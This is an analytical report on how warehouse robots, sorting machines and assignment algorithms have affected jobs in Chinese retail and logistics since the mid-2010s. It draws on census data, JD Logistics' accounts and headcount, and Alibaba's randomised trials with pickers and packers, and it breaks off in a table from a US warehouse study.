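# Automation and Jobs in Chinese Retail and Logistics since the Mid-2010s

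## The workforce and how automation can change it

Since about 2015 Chinese retailers, parcel companies and delivery platforms have automated a growing share of the work of getting goods to customers. Robots carry shelves around the warehouses of e-commerce companies such as JD.com and Alibaba. Machines scan labels and sort parcels at the parcel companies' hubs. Software at Meituan, the largest food-delivery platform, assigns meals to riders and sets their delivery deadlines. Driverless vans have recently begun to carry parcels between depots and neighbourhoods.

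Chinese retailers and logistics companies automated during a boom in online shopping, which makes the effect of automation on jobs hard to measure. A sorting machine can do the work of a dozen people in one hub while the company that bought it hires thousands elsewhere. Separating the effect of the machines from that of the boom requires some care about who the workers are and what a headcount can prove.

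### The size of the workforce

The figures below come from the economic census that the National Bureau of Statistics runs every five years, as reported in its communiqués for 2013, 2018 and 2023: the *Communiqué on Major Data of the Third National Economic Census (No. 1)* (2014), the *Communiqué on the Fourth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2019) and the *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 2)* (2024). "Legal entities" are mostly companies. "Self-employed units" are family shops, market stalls, owner-drivers and the like, and anyone who works for them.

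| Persons employed at year end, millions | 2013 | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail, legal entities | 33.2 | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Wholesale and retail, self-employed units | 41.7 (licensed only) | 64.4 | 82.2 |
| Transport, storage and post, legal entities | 13.0 | 14.3 | 15.8 |
| Transport, storage and post, self-employed units | 16.7 (licensed only) | 11.7 | 12.7 |

In 2023, trade employed about 135 million people and transport, storage and post about 29 million. Company employment rose in both sectors in both five-year periods, much faster in trade. The self-employed rows are comparable only from 2018 on because the 2013 census covered only licensed businesses, so the apparent loss of five million self-employed transport workers after 2013 is unreliable. The census figures also should not be combined with other official series. A count based on business registrations, which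 DBnomics' *Number of Engaged Persons in Private Enterprises and Self-employed Individuals* (2025) reproduces, shows 145 million people in wholesale and retail in 2018, while the census shows 104.5 million.

China's postal regulator, the State Post Bureau, counted 198.95 billion express parcels in 2025, up 13.6% from 2024. The 2015 count was about 20.7 billion, so volume rose nearly tenfold in a decade, or roughly 25% a year. The 2025 total equaled 141 parcels per inhabitant, and volume peaked at 777 million items in one day, according to Xinhua's *China accounts for over 60 percent of global courier parcel growth* (2026).

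Parcel growth has since slowed. Volume rose 7.1% year on year in the first two months of 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's postal industry maintains steady growth in first two months* (2026). The increase for the first ten months was only 3.8%, and October's volume was 0.5% lower than a year earlier, according to the bureau's release, *前10个月邮政行业寄递业务量同比增长3.3%* (2026).

### Who does the work, and for whom

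At the end of 2023, women held 48% of the jobs in wholesale and retail but 24% of those in transport, storage and post. Their share is lower still among riders, who deliver meals and other immediate orders by scooter. *Gendered Organisation of Platform Food Delivery Work in China* (Zhang and Chan, 2025) reports that about 90% of Meituan's riders are men. When a sale moves from a shop to scooter delivery, work therefore tends to move from women to men, even if the number of jobs stays the same.

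Many riders and parcel couriers are rural migrants. The National Bureau of Statistics of China defines rural migrants as people from the countryside who spend at least six months of the year working outside their home township or in non-farm jobs within it. Zhang did 16 months of fieldwork, mainly in Shenzhen, and worked as a rider for part of that time. A former hiring supervisor told him, "What we most want to recruit are those who are really poor". Such recruits could not afford to turn down orders. One 22-year-old shared a two-bedroom flat with 17 other people. Supervisors took the rent out of riders' wages, but turnover was still high.

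Delivery and warehouse workers are often not employed by the company named on their uniform. Several of the largest express brands run the long-distance network and leave collection and delivery to franchisees, local firms that hire their own couriers. Food platforms outsource much of their full-time delivery to contractors who run local stations. Labour agencies supply warehouses with temporary workers before major sales events. JD.com is the main exception. It employs most of its couriers directly, which makes its headcount unusually useful as evidence about jobs.

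This leaves a large gap in the statistics. Zhang and Chan estimate that there are 11 to 12 million food-delivery riders, over seven million of them at Meituan. Yet companies in the census category for food delivery and takeout employed just 271,000 people at the end of 2023, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on the Fifth National Economic Census (No. 4)* (2024). The two figures are not fully comparable, because the rider estimate probably includes many people who deliver part-time or for only a few months, so it overstates the number at work on a given day. Correcting for this would not plausibly close the forty-to-one gap.

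The census communiqués do not list couriers separately. Companies in the postal branch, which includes express delivery, had 1.58 million staff at the end of 2023. If those people alone had handled the parcels of 2025, each of them, including managers and clerks, would have had to handle about 345 every day of the year. Franchisees' informal hires and other outsourced workers presumably make up many of the workers missing from that count. A brand's reported headcount may therefore stay the same when a hub replaces 200 agency sorters with a machine, and it rises when the brand takes 200 contract couriers onto its books, although nobody has gained a job.

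### Displacement, scale and new tasks

Automation changes the demand for labour in three ways. The first is displacement, in which a machine or program takes over tasks that workers did, so the same output needs less labour. This can happen without dismissals. Turnover in Chinese delivery is so high that a company can shrink a team in a few months by not replacing workers who quit.

The scale effect increases the demand for workers. Automation makes a service cheaper or faster, so customers buy more of it and the company needs more people for the work machines cannot do. For example, faster sorting brings more parcels to local stations, and workers still have to carry them upstairs to customers. The third channel is new tasks, such as maintaining robots, handling parcels that scanners reject, and monitoring driverless vans from a control room.

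A simple accounting rule ties these together:

employment = labour per parcel × number of parcels

Labour per parcel is the working time, or the number of workers, that a given number of parcels requires. Displacement lowers it, and new tasks raise it a little. The scale effect changes the number of parcels. Employment depends on labour per parcel multiplied by parcel volume. Suppose labour per parcel falls 10% a year. If volume grows 25%, employment changes by a factor of 0.90 × 1.25 = 1.125, a rise of 12.5%. If volume grows only 5%, the factor is 0.90 × 1.05 = 0.945, and employment falls 5.5%. Employment holds steady when volume grows by 1/0.90 − 1, or about 11%.

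The 10% is an illustration, not a measured rate for the industry, but the volume figures are real. At the average growth rate of 2015 to 2025, companies could have cut labour per parcel by a tenth every year and still hired heavily. At 2025's growth rate of 13.6%, the same cuts would have left room for about 2% more jobs. At the 3.8% growth rate from early 2026 to October, they would remove between 6% and 7% of jobs a year, and employment would hold only if labour per parcel fell by less than 3.7%. The same pace of automation can therefore accompany a hiring boom in one year and a shrinking workforce in the next, depending on how fast parcel volume grows.

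The trade sector shows a similar pattern, measured in sales instead of parcels. Xinhua's *China's tertiary industry boosts job creation* (2019) reported that between 2013 and 2018 the staff of wholesale and retail companies grew 20.9% and turnover per worker grew 19.1%. Labour per yuan of sales thus fell by about 16%, but employment rose because sales grew by about 44%. From 2018 to 2023 staff grew 32.9% and revenue 74.5%, so labour per yuan fell another 24%.

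Automation does not explain all of that. The revenue figures are in current prices, and nearly half the 2023 total came from wholesalers of minerals, building materials and chemicals, whose prices fluctuate. Labour per parcel also falls when couriers' rounds become denser, when customers collect their parcels from lockers, or, if labour is measured in workers rather than hours, when everyone works longer days. Outsourcing lowers the reported figure without reducing the actual labour.

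### What would have happened otherwise

A growing workforce does not show that machines displaced nobody. For one thing, a total can rise while parts of it shrink. Retail companies employed 13.9 million people in 2013, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on Major Data of The Third National Economic Census (No. 3)* (2014), and 23.3 million ten years later. Over the same decade employment in "integrated retail", the category for department stores and supermarkets, fell from 3.8 to 3.4 million, while the category that covers stalls and selling without a shop went from 0.8 to 3.1 million. The cashier who lost a job and the packer who found one may well be different people in different cities. (Online competition is a likelier cause of that shift than any machine in the store.)

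The deeper difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the automation. If volume in the same example grows 25% a year and labour per parcel falls 10% a year, after five years the company handles three times as many parcels with 80% more workers. Whether automation created or destroyed jobs there depends on how fast volume would have grown without it, which nobody has observed.

Automation added jobs if parcel volume would have grown by less than 12.5% a year without it. If cheap, fast delivery drove much of the boom, volume might otherwise have grown just 10% a year. With labour per parcel unchanged, the workforce would then have grown 61%, which is less than it actually did. If people would have moved online anyway, volume might have grown 20% a year and the workforce 149%. In that case automation kept many jobs from being created, even though the payroll never shrank in any year.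 Company accounts would look the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is right.

### Jobs outside logistics

More deliveries also mean more packaging, more vans, more fuel and more factory orders, so some of the jobs that depend on logistics lie in other industries. Li Lyuxiu, Fu Hanzhao and colleagues at Beijing Normal University tried to count them in *Compilation of China’s Logistics Industry Input-Output Tables and Estimation of Its Contributions*. An input-output table records how much each industry buys from every other. The researchers first split logistics activities out of transport, warehousing, post, trade and other sectors. They then computed the employment that final demand supports, directly and through chains of suppliers:

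jobs = q (I − A)⁻¹ Y

Here Y is final demand for each industry's output, A holds the inputs each industry needs per unit of output, I is the identity matrix, and q is the number of workers per unit of output. The inverse adds up inputs along the whole supply chain, including the van, the steel in the van, and the ore in the steel. To isolate logistics, the researchers removed it from the table, recalculated, and took the difference between the two results.

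In 2023, logistics was tied to an estimated 10.2 million jobs. About 2.4 million came from logistics' own chain, and 1.6 million were logistics jobs supported by demand from other industries. The remaining 6.2 million were jobs in other industries that logistics supported through its purchases, or about one and a half for each logistics job.

The paper's estimate of 10.2 million jobs is not very reliable. Li and colleagues give 46.9 million for 2023 in slides on the same study, more than four times as many, and their figure for logistics' own chain alone nearly equals the paper's total. In the paper, the 10.2 million jobs are 6.23% of national employment, which implies a base of about 164 million workers. The 2023 census counted 608 million in industry and services, so the base must leave out most of them, probably including most of the self-employed and most employees of private firms, the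 groups that deliver parcels.

Both versions show a decline after 2020, from 12.3 to 10.2 million jobs in the paper and from 49.6 to 46.9 million in the slides. The paper attributes it to the pandemic's damage to downstream firms. Falling labour per parcel would also produce a decline, since automation lowers q, and the method cannot separate the two causes. An input-output table records who buys from whom at a given time, so it can identify the jobs that depend on logistics but cannot show how many there would have been without automation.

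### What each kind of evidence can prove

Field experiments come closest to showing what would have happened without the automation. A company gives a new machine or software rule to randomly chosen workers and changes nothing for the rest. Because the two groups differ only by chance, any gap in speed, errors or earnings too large to be chance is the effect of the change. This evidence is strong but narrow, since it usually covers one company's sites for a limited time and cannot show how many people the company will hire next year.

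Regional comparisons rank second as evidence. Economists estimate each area's exposure to robots from its past mix of industries, then check whether employment or wages changed differently where exposure was high. This method captures effects that an experiment misses, including displaced workers finding other jobs nearby. It is reliable only if the areas would otherwise have followed similar paths. The strongest Chinese estimates concern factory robots, so they are indirect evidence for warehouses and couriers.

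Company accounts give actual volumes, costs and staff numbers. One can often use these to work out labour per parcel, but not why it fell, and the accounts have all the gaps in headcounts described above. Interviews and fieldwork are weaker still on numbers, but they are often the best source on job quality. We can learn from Zhang and Chan's riders that stations deduct scooter payments from wages and how this ties a rider to the job for months, but not how many stations do it.

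Executives' statements are the weakest evidence. A founder who promises a warehouse without people, or that no one will lose a job, is speaking to investors, officials and staff, and the promise shows intention at most. Forecasts need the same caution, even from bodies with good data. CCPIT's *Nation's annual parcel volume hits nearly 200 billion* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the postal authorities expected 214 billion parcels for the year, which would have required growth of about 7.5%. Volume grew at about half that rate over the first ten months and fell slightly in October.

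## JD.com's automated warehouses and its headcount

In 2018 JD.com had a new warehouse in Shanghai that could organise, pack and ship 200,000 orders a day with four employees, according to Axios' *In China, a picture of how warehouse jobs can vanish*. The company's founder, Liu Qiangdong, said the same year that he hoped JD.com would one day be fully automated. At the end of 2025 JD Logistics, the subsidiary that runs the company's warehouses and deliveries, had 682,705 employees, more than twice as many as four years earlier.

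The automated warehouse and JD.com's headcount are less contradictory than they seem, because the 200,000 orders were the capacity of one building and most of the employees appear to work in delivery.

### The warehouse with four employees

All four employees serviced the robots. Dividing 200,000 orders a day by four gives 50,000 per person, but this compares the warehouse's maximum capacity with its maintenance crew, so it doesn't measure labour per parcel. It leaves out the drivers who took the parcels away, the couriers who delivered them, and the engineers who wrote the software. Axios did not mention who unloaded and checked incoming stock, or whether other firms supplied cleaners, guards or agency workers, as they often do in Chinese warehouses.

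Axios also did not report what the building stored. JD.com sells everything from books to refrigerators, and its own researchers have found that even the most automated warehouses need people to pack oddly shaped items. A site without packers presumably handled small boxed goods. Refrigerators are stored elsewhere, and JD Logistics has more than 200 warehouses that can hold bulky and heavy items, according to its *Announcement of the Results* (2026), which covers the first half of the year.

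The Shanghai site does not look typical. In June 2026 JD Logistics ran over 1,800 warehouses of its own. Four workers in each would total about 7,200, and nothing in the company's staff figures suggests a number that low. The system it is now installing at one site after another still has a person at the picking station. One large clothing warehouse with hundreds of the system's robots handles a little over 30,000 orders on its busiest days, less than a sixth of the capacity reported for Shanghai.

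JD.com told Axios in 2018 that it wanted speed and reliability, not fewer workers, and that it would move its warehouse staff to other jobs. Axios, however, described the research team as looking for ways to "eliminate costly workers". Neither statement is evidence of what happened to the staff.

### How goods-to-person picking works

In a conventional warehouse, workers walk or drive along the aisles and collect the products for each order. Goods-to-person picking replaces the walk:

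1. Software assigns each incoming order to a station where a worker is standing.
2. It chooses racks that hold the products and sends robots to fetch them.
3. The worker takes the products from the rack and packs them, or passes them on for packing.
4. The robot carries the rack back to storage and collects another.

The robots eliminate the need for workers to walk to the items, but workers still pick them up by hand. Each picker can therefore fill more orders per hour, so a warehouse needs fewer pickers for the same number of orders.

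Choosing the racks is the hard part. Suppose a station has two open orders, one for a novel and a phone case and the other for just the same novel. Rack A holds both products, rack B only the novel, and rack C only the phone case. Software that takes the orders one at a time and always calls the nearest rack might bring B, then C, then B again, even though bringing A once would fill both orders.

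A textbook version of the choice, much simpler than what a real warehouse needs, looks like this:

minimise Σ d(r,s) · x(r,s)

Here x(r,s) equals 1 if a robot takes rack r to station s and 0 otherwise, and d(r,s) is the distance it travels. The solution can't send a rack to two stations at once, and it must send each station at least one rack holding each product it needs. With 1,000 racks and 20 stations, there are 20,000 yes-or-no choices. The software must also assign a robot to each trip, plan its path, and keep hundreds of robots from blocking one another.

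JD.com's warehouse robots have to match racks to workers every five seconds, according to Chicago Booth's *How Online Retailers Can Fulfill Orders Better*. The article summarises a 2022 paper by Hengle Qin and colleagues from JD.com and three universities. JD.com first tried commercial software, which was too slow, and many of its automated warehouses did not ship enough parcels to justify their construction cost. Qin's team split the problem into layers, each with its own algorithms, and kept adjusting them as demand changed. One layer connects the warehouse to order processing. The researchers report that the system coped when orders rose to ten times their normal level during the pandemic.

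The robots alone did not save much. The gains depended on scheduling software that took years to develop, which is one reason to doubt that JD.com could simply have copied its 2018 warehouse across the country.

The main evidence of gains is that JD.com's fulfilment cost fell from 7.2% of sales in 2016 to 6.5% in 2020. This drop of about a tenth per yuan of sales equals roughly $0.8 billion a year on 2020 revenue of $114 billion. But the ratio covers the whole company, including delivery and warehouses without robots. It also falls when customers buy more expensive goods or couriers' stops are closer together. For this figure, Qin and colleagues had no comparison group of similar warehouses without the algorithms, and some of the researchers worked for JD.com. The figure is consistent with a substantial saving from robots, but it does not isolate their effect or include the number of workers.

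The researchers also wrote that "100% automation is not ideal", since people still have to supervise, repair robots and pack awkward items. But they had not found a point at which further investment in robots stopped paying off. Their view is therefore closer to Liu's hope than the quotation suggests, though it leaves a small amount of work for people.

### The LangzuTech warehouses

JD Logistics now installs its own goods-to-person system, LangzuTech. Its robots carry boxes instead of whole racks, and lifting robots reach shelves up to 12 metres high. A warehouse can start with one zone and add robots and stations later, according to *From Fixed Capacity to Elastic Fulfillment* (2026), a post on JD.com's corporate blog. This makes the system cheaper to try and lets the company automate a warehouse while people continue to work in it.

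The blog post reports that workers at clothing warehouses put new stock on the shelves five to six times as efficiently, and that one pharmaceutical warehouse cut its handling cost per order by up to 50%. Another passage describes a warehouse serving pharmacies around Beijing whose capacity rose by about 600%. JD Logistics chose which sites to report and has an interest in favorable figures, because it also markets the technology to other companies. The 50% saving is the best result, and the post does not give hours worked or staff numbers before and after automation.

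Even if the figures are accurate, they do not show whether the sites lost jobs. A warehouse that halves its labour per order but handles seven times as many orders (a 600% increase) needs three and a half times as many workers. However, some of the new orders may come from older warehouses that the company has emptied or closed, so total jobs across the network could fall even if the automated site hires more workers.

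JD Logistics had the system in over 20 of its more than 1,600 warehouses at the end of 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*, and in over 30 of more than 1,800 by June 2026. That is still under 2% of its warehouses, although automated sites are probably larger than average. In June 2026 it also had 46 highly automated logistics parks under the name Asia No. 1, one more than in December. At some parks a robotic arm loads parcels into wheeled cages around the clock.

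### Headcount, revenue and labour costs

JD Logistics had about 316,000 employees at the end of 2021 and about 499,000 at the end of 2024, according to the company's annual reports. Revenue in 2021 was 104.7 billion yuan, or about 3.0 employees per million yuan of revenue. The table gives the later figures. Its last column totals the twelve months to June 2026 so that every column covers a full year of revenue and costs.

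| | 2024 | 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at end of period | about 499,000 | 682,705 | 637,406 |
| Revenue, billion yuan | 182.8 | 217.1 | 243.3 |
| Employees per million yuan of revenue | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Cost of operational staff, billion yuan | 61.5 | 79.9 | 89.4 |
| Outsourcing cost, billion yuan | 63.3 | 73.7 | 85.8 |
| Staff and outsourcing costs, share of revenue | 68% | 71% | 72% |

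Between 2021 and 2024, the number of employees per million yuan of revenue fell by about a tenth. At the 2021 ratio, the company would have had about 552,000 employees in 2024, 53,000 more than it did. That difference is not a count of jobs lost to robots, partly because JD Logistics bought Deppon in July 2022, a large trucking and heavy freight company with a different mix of labour. Prices also changed, and outside firms did a large part of the work throughout the period.

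The Deppon purchase also accounts for some of the 183,000 employees added in those three years, though how many is unknown. These workers already had jobs, so adding them to JD Logistics' headcount created no new ones. Operating costs rose 29% in 2022, mainly because of Deppon's wages, outsourcing and rent, according to Yicai Global's *JD Logistics Shares Tumble*. Revenue first included a full year of Deppon in 2023, so the 9.7% rise in 2024 is a better guide to the company's underlying growth than the 75% increase since 2021.

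The jump of 184,000 employees in 2025 came instead from JD.com's move into food delivery, for which JD Logistics began hiring full-time riders in the second quarter. The company attributes its higher wage bill mainly to having more riders and more staff in delivery and warehouse management.

Revenue from customers outside the JD.com group grew 7.1% that year. If the workforce outside food delivery had grown at the same rate, it would have added about 35,000 people, leaving nearly 150,000 of the increase to food delivery. This rough estimate could be off by tens of thousands, but food delivery clearly accounted for more of the surge than warehouses did. Many of the riders had presumably delivered for other platforms or as freelancers before.

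A third change came on 31 October 2025, when JD Logistics completed its purchase of its parent's on-demand delivery business. The purchase brought in crowdsourced riders, who accept individual orders through an app and are not employees, so it seems to have added much more to outsourcing costs than to headcount.

The ratio of 3.1 for 2025 is based on the December workforce and revenue for the full year, but the riders joined during the year. Using the average of the workforce at the start and end of the year gives 2.7, the same as in 2024, so the apparent loss of efficiency in 2025 is mostly an effect of timing.

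The combined share of staff and outsourcing costs is a more informative measure, since moving a worker from staff to outsourced work, or back, does not by itself change it. It also includes payments to haulage firms, which cover some trucks and fuel. This share rose from 68% to 72% of revenue while the company was installing robots, probably because food delivery needs a lot of labour per yuan of revenue. There may well be savings inside the warehouses, but they are too small to outweigh the change in the business and cannot be isolated from company totals.

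The staff tables also do not separate warehouse workers from couriers. They list 610,657 people under "operations" in June 2026. Elsewhere, JD Logistics counts nearly 500,000 "in-house delivery and operation personnel", including full-time riders, in its last-mile network. The remaining 110,000 or so might be warehouse and sorting staff, but they could also include drivers, customer service workers or employees of the freight subsidiaries. The company does not define the two groups precisely enough for the difference to be used as a count of warehouse jobs.

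### The fall in early 2026

JD Logistics lost 45,299 employees, or 6.6%, in the first half of 2026. Nearly all of them worked in operations, while the research and development staff grew by 256.

| | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | 655,327 | 610,657 |
| In-house delivery and operation personnel | over 540,000 | nearly 500,000 |
| Own warehouses | over 1,600 | over 1,800 |
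| Warehouses in China with LangzuTech | over 20 | over 30 |

Warehouse robots can explain very little of the fall of 44,670 in operations headcount. The company added the LangzuTech system at roughly ten sites. To account for the whole fall, each site would have had to lose about 4,500 employees in six months, which is implausible for one warehouse. The network was also growing. The group that includes the riders shrank by more than 40,000, so everyone else in operations accounts for at most a few thousand of the lost jobs. The company also has thousands of driverless vans, which save couriers some trips, but there were hardly enough of them to replace tens of thousands of people that quickly.

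JD Logistics' outsourcing costs rose 40.5% year on year in the second quarter, to 23.7 billion yuan. The company attributes the increase mainly to the on-demand business it had bought from JD.com the previous October. Much of the increase may therefore be a cost that moved from the parent's accounts to the subsidiary's, with the same riders doing the same work, so it does not show that riders moved to outside contractors.

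A comparison with the previous quarter avoids this problem, because the accounts already included the on-demand business by then. Between the first quarter (calculated by subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals) and the second, the cost of operational staff fell from 22.6 to 21.9 billion yuan, while outsourcing costs rose from 22.4 to 23.7 billion. That fits a move to contractors. However, revenue also rose, and outsourcing was about 37% of it in both quarters. If contractors had taken over a large share of the riders' work, that percentage would probably have increased, unless the company was also saving on other outside services.

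JD Logistics also publishes its total spending on people, including "external personnel who work for JD Logistics". This rose from 110.2 billion yuan in 2025 to 119.7 billion in the year to June 2026. After subtracting the company's own employee expenses, spending on outside workers fell from about 21.3 billion to 20.2 billion, while outsourcing costs rose by 12 billion. The extra outsourcing money must have paid for something that JD Logistics does not count as external personnel, possibly crowdsourced riders or trucking firms. If it went to riders, the total excludes them and would not reflect a shift from employees to freelancers.

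Food delivery may have needed fewer full-time riders. JD.com entered the market in 2025 with heavy subsidies and was cutting its losses by 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from food delivery, overseas trade and other new businesses was about half that of a year earlier, according to Caixin's *京东集团三季度营收增长3.5% 京东外卖、海外等新业务收入“砍半”* (2026). Part of that fall could reflect changes in how the group divides up its business, so it is not a measure of meals delivered. JD.com's managers said that orders had risen from the second quarter and that delivery had become more efficient with scale, according to 东方财富网's *京东三季度收入增长3.5%* (2026). More orders per trip would reduce the number of riders needed, and software that combines orders may have helped.

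The best explanation for the fall in headcount is a reduction in full-time riders after a year of very fast hiring, with crowdsourced riders and fuller trips covering some of the work. The accounts do not give the share of each. Seasonal differences may also have contributed, since December and June are different points in the delivery year. Warehouse automation has the least support, although the falling headcount and growing number of robots on their own would suggest it.

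JD Logistics' year-on-year revenue growth has since slowed, from 24.3% in the second quarter to 16.1% in the third, when revenue was 64.0 billion yuan, according to 东方财富网's *京东物流第三季度收入639.5亿元 同比增长16.1% 经调整经营利润增长37.9%* (2026). From November 2026, year-on-year comparisons will include the on-demand business in both years, so later results will show underlying growth more clearly. They will also be a harder test of employment growth, because until now the company has been able to grow by buying or taking over other businesses.

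### What happened to individual workers

JD Logistics' staff tables don't show how many people joined or left, so the change in headcount reveals only the net difference. If a fifth of the December workforce, about 137,000 people, had left during the first half of 2026, the company would still have reported a fall of 45,000 if it had hired about 91,000 others.

Average pay is no more informative. JD.com spent 88.9 billion yuan on its employees in 2025, or about 150,000 yuan per employee based on the average headcount for the year. That sum includes social insurance, bonuses, share awards and the salaries of managers and engineers. It does not show what a picker earned, or whether the picker's pay rose after the robots arrived and the station began to handle more orders per hour.

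Agency workers are even harder to track. The headcount omits them, and the company combines payments for outside sorting and labour with payments to trucking companies in an outsourcing total of more than 70 billion yuan a year. Any saving on temporary workers is therefore not visible separately. Automation may affect these workers first, because the company can reduce their numbers by requesting fewer from the agency.

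Checking whether JD.com kept its 2018 promise to move its warehouse staff to other jobs would require payroll records that follow the same people from before a robot installation until well after it. Headcount alone cannot show this, because it is the same whether a 45-year-old picker becomes a robot technician in the same building or quits while JD Logistics hires a young rider in another province.

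## Alibaba's warehouse experiments with algorithmic instructions

Alibaba let researchers run randomised trials in its warehouses in 2018 and 2019. The trials address a narrower question than JD.com's accounts but offer firmer evidence. In JD.com's accounts, the effect of warehouse automation can't be separated from everything else that changed at the company. One Alibaba trial changed how pickers, who collect ordered goods from the shelves, received their instructions. Another changed the instructions for packers, who put the goods into boxes. In both trials, people still did all the physical work.

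### Who hands out the pick lists

In *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity*, Bai, Dai and colleagues (2022) tested whether pickers would see work assigned by a machine as fairer than work assigned by a person, and whether they would then work differently. Pickers work through a series of lists of about 20 items each. Some lists include heavy goods or require a lot of walking, so pickers may suspect that the person assigning them saves the easy ones for friends.

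The trial ran for 15 days in 2019 with 50 pickers in one warehouse. Half of them scanned a bar code with a handheld device, which displayed a pick list that appeared to come from an algorithm. The other half got their lists from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm (Olin Business School, 2021). The lists were equally difficult in both groups, and everyone read them on the same kind of device while picking, so the groups differed only in where the lists appeared to come from.

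Pickers in the machine group rated the assignment process 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations fairer than the other group did. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average picker in the machine group would have given a higher rating than about five in six pickers in the other group. The machine group also picked 17.86% faster, or 15.56% faster after adjusting for workers' demographics, the time of day and the actual workload, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap*.

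The proposed mechanism is trust in the procedure. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* explains that the machine's lists were no easier, so any effect had to come from what the pickers believed about them. The speed gain was larger among workers who cared more about fairness or the difficulty of their lists. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the researchers randomised the source of the lists and could not randomise the feeling of fairness. Being handed work by a manager might also slow people down for other reasons.

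The researchers acknowledge that fifty people is a small sample. They recorded 4,486 completed lists, but with only about 25 pickers in each group, a few unusually quick workers could shift the average. The fairness result rests on 108 questionnaires, or about two per worker. But Bai and colleagues found the same main results in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also ran online experiments in the United States, where people who imagined themselves as pickers also considered the machine fairer. Those experiments support the finding about perceptions but provide little evidence about speed in a real warehouse.

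The comparison group is a bigger problem for applying the 16% to 18% gap elsewhere. Pickers in this warehouse normally took a printed list from a pile on a table, so neither group was working in the usual way. Part of the gap may exist because the human distributor slowed pickers down, and the trial did not measure how much faster they worked with the machine than with the pile. A company that already hands out lists impersonally might gain very little.

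The human distributor had to follow the algorithm, so the trial also did not test whether software assigns work better than a supervisor who knows the staff. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) tested this in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where an algorithm replaced managers in assigning cases to randomly chosen legal analysts. The share of cases finished on time fell by about 5 percentage points, from a base of about 40%, because managers had been giving complex cases to experienced analysts. Pick lists are far more alike than legal cases, so a warehouse has less to lose by assigning work without a supervisor's knowledge of the staff.

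### Predicting when packers will change the box

Packing software chooses which items go into which box, and in what order, to save space. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the software's instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box. These departures lengthened packing time, presumably because packers often tried the recommended box before starting again with another.

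The researchers identified two reasons why packers departed from the software's instructions. Sometimes packers had a better solution, based on information the software lacked. For instance, a program that treats a winter coat as a rigid block cannot allow for someone squashing it. In other cases the instruction was too complex to follow exactly, or the packer did not want to try. A set of items may fit only if the packer turns them in awkward ways, and frustrated workers then reach for a larger box, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Washington People* (2024).

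Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages a packer was likely to move to a larger box. For these "targeted packages", the revised algorithm recommended a larger box from the start. They randomly assigned orders to the old or the revised algorithm in a trial at Cainiao, Alibaba's logistics division, from 27 August to 9 September 2018. The trial covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, making it much larger than the experiment with the pickers.

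Packers switched to a larger box than recommended for 29.5% of targeted packages under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one. Some of this drop was automatic, because the new algorithm recommended boxes that packers would have taken anyway. Packing time, the better measure, fell by 4.5% for targeted packages.

The saving across all packages was much smaller than the 4.5% saving on targeted packages. If packers changed the box for 29.5% of targeted packages but departed from instructions for only 5.8% of all packages, targeted packages made up at most about a fifth of the total (5.8 / 29.5 = 0.197). A 4.5% saving on a fifth of packages is about 0.9% of total packing time, or somewhat more if targeted packages take longer than average to pack. This estimate assumes that the 5.8% rate also held during the trial, but the saving would have to be several times larger to have much effect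 on the number of packers needed.

The new algorithm also uses more cardboard. Under the old one, packers did not switch to a larger box for about 70% of targeted packages, so the new one must sometimes recommend a larger box than the goods need. According to *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (Miller, 2020), the time saved is worth more than the extra material, and Alibaba could save over $2.6 million a year.

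### Pay, effort and discretion

The pickers earned an hourly wage, so working faster did not in itself raise their pay. With 15.56% to 17.86% more output per hour, the wage cost of each item falls by roughly 13.5% to 15%, and that direct saving went to the employer. The pickers benefited from a procedure they considered fairer, but they did more work per hour for the same pay. The packers would share the gain from the time they saved if they were paid by the piece, but the employer would keep it if they were paid by the hour.

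High fairness ratings do not show that workers are getting a good deal. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025), Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues hired 382 people to make tools in Minecraft under human or AI managers, whose ratings of their work set their pay. One AI manager, which applied rules written by people, paid an average of 18 cents a round, while human managers paid 29. Its workers felt no less fairly treated and stayed just as motivated. Another AI manager paid 60% less than the humans did, and this lowered both fairness ratings and motivation. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes, and people who depend on a warehouse wage would probably notice a pay cut sooner.

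The packers could still reject the recommended box, and they did so for nearly a quarter of targeted packages even after the revision. The new algorithm also gave them fewer instructions that were hard to carry out. The researchers wrote, in a passage that Miller quotes, that AI should provide support "while always empowering human judgment, oversight and discretion". That was their aim, but a company could use the same records of packers' choices to design work that needs less judgment.

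Neither trial measured job losses, which would be hard to detect in about two weeks. If every picker sped up as much as the machine group did, the same orders would need 13.5% to 15% fewer picking hours. The warehouse could then hire fewer people or take on more orders, but it would make that choice months after the trials ended.

Short trials can also end before managers raise targets. Suppose a manager learns that pickers who used to collect 100 items an hour can collect 116, and makes 116 the new minimum. Extra effort that was voluntary during the trial then becomes a condition of keeping the job. Pickers might then find the work much worse, even if they still consider the lists fair.

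### Robots and job quality in a United States study

*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025), a study of American warehouses, gives a less favourable picture of automation once it is part of the daily routine. Kowalski surveyed 1,506 hourly workers in 16 warehouses of one online retailer in 2022 and 2023. Five warehouses used carts that workers pulled by hand, six used conveyor belts, and five used collaborative robots, which share the work with people. Some of these robots travel with or between workers, and others are goods-to-person robots, the type JD.com uses.

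The table converts the results to a scale from 0 to 100. The robot and cart figures cover workers in all jobs at those sites and are adjusted for pay, age, department and other differences. The last column compares people who worked directly with each type of robot. Parentheses mark differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Workers' reports | Robot sites minus cart sites | Goods-to-person minus mobile robots |
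|---|---|---|
| Say over decisions at work | −6.6 | (−3.0) |
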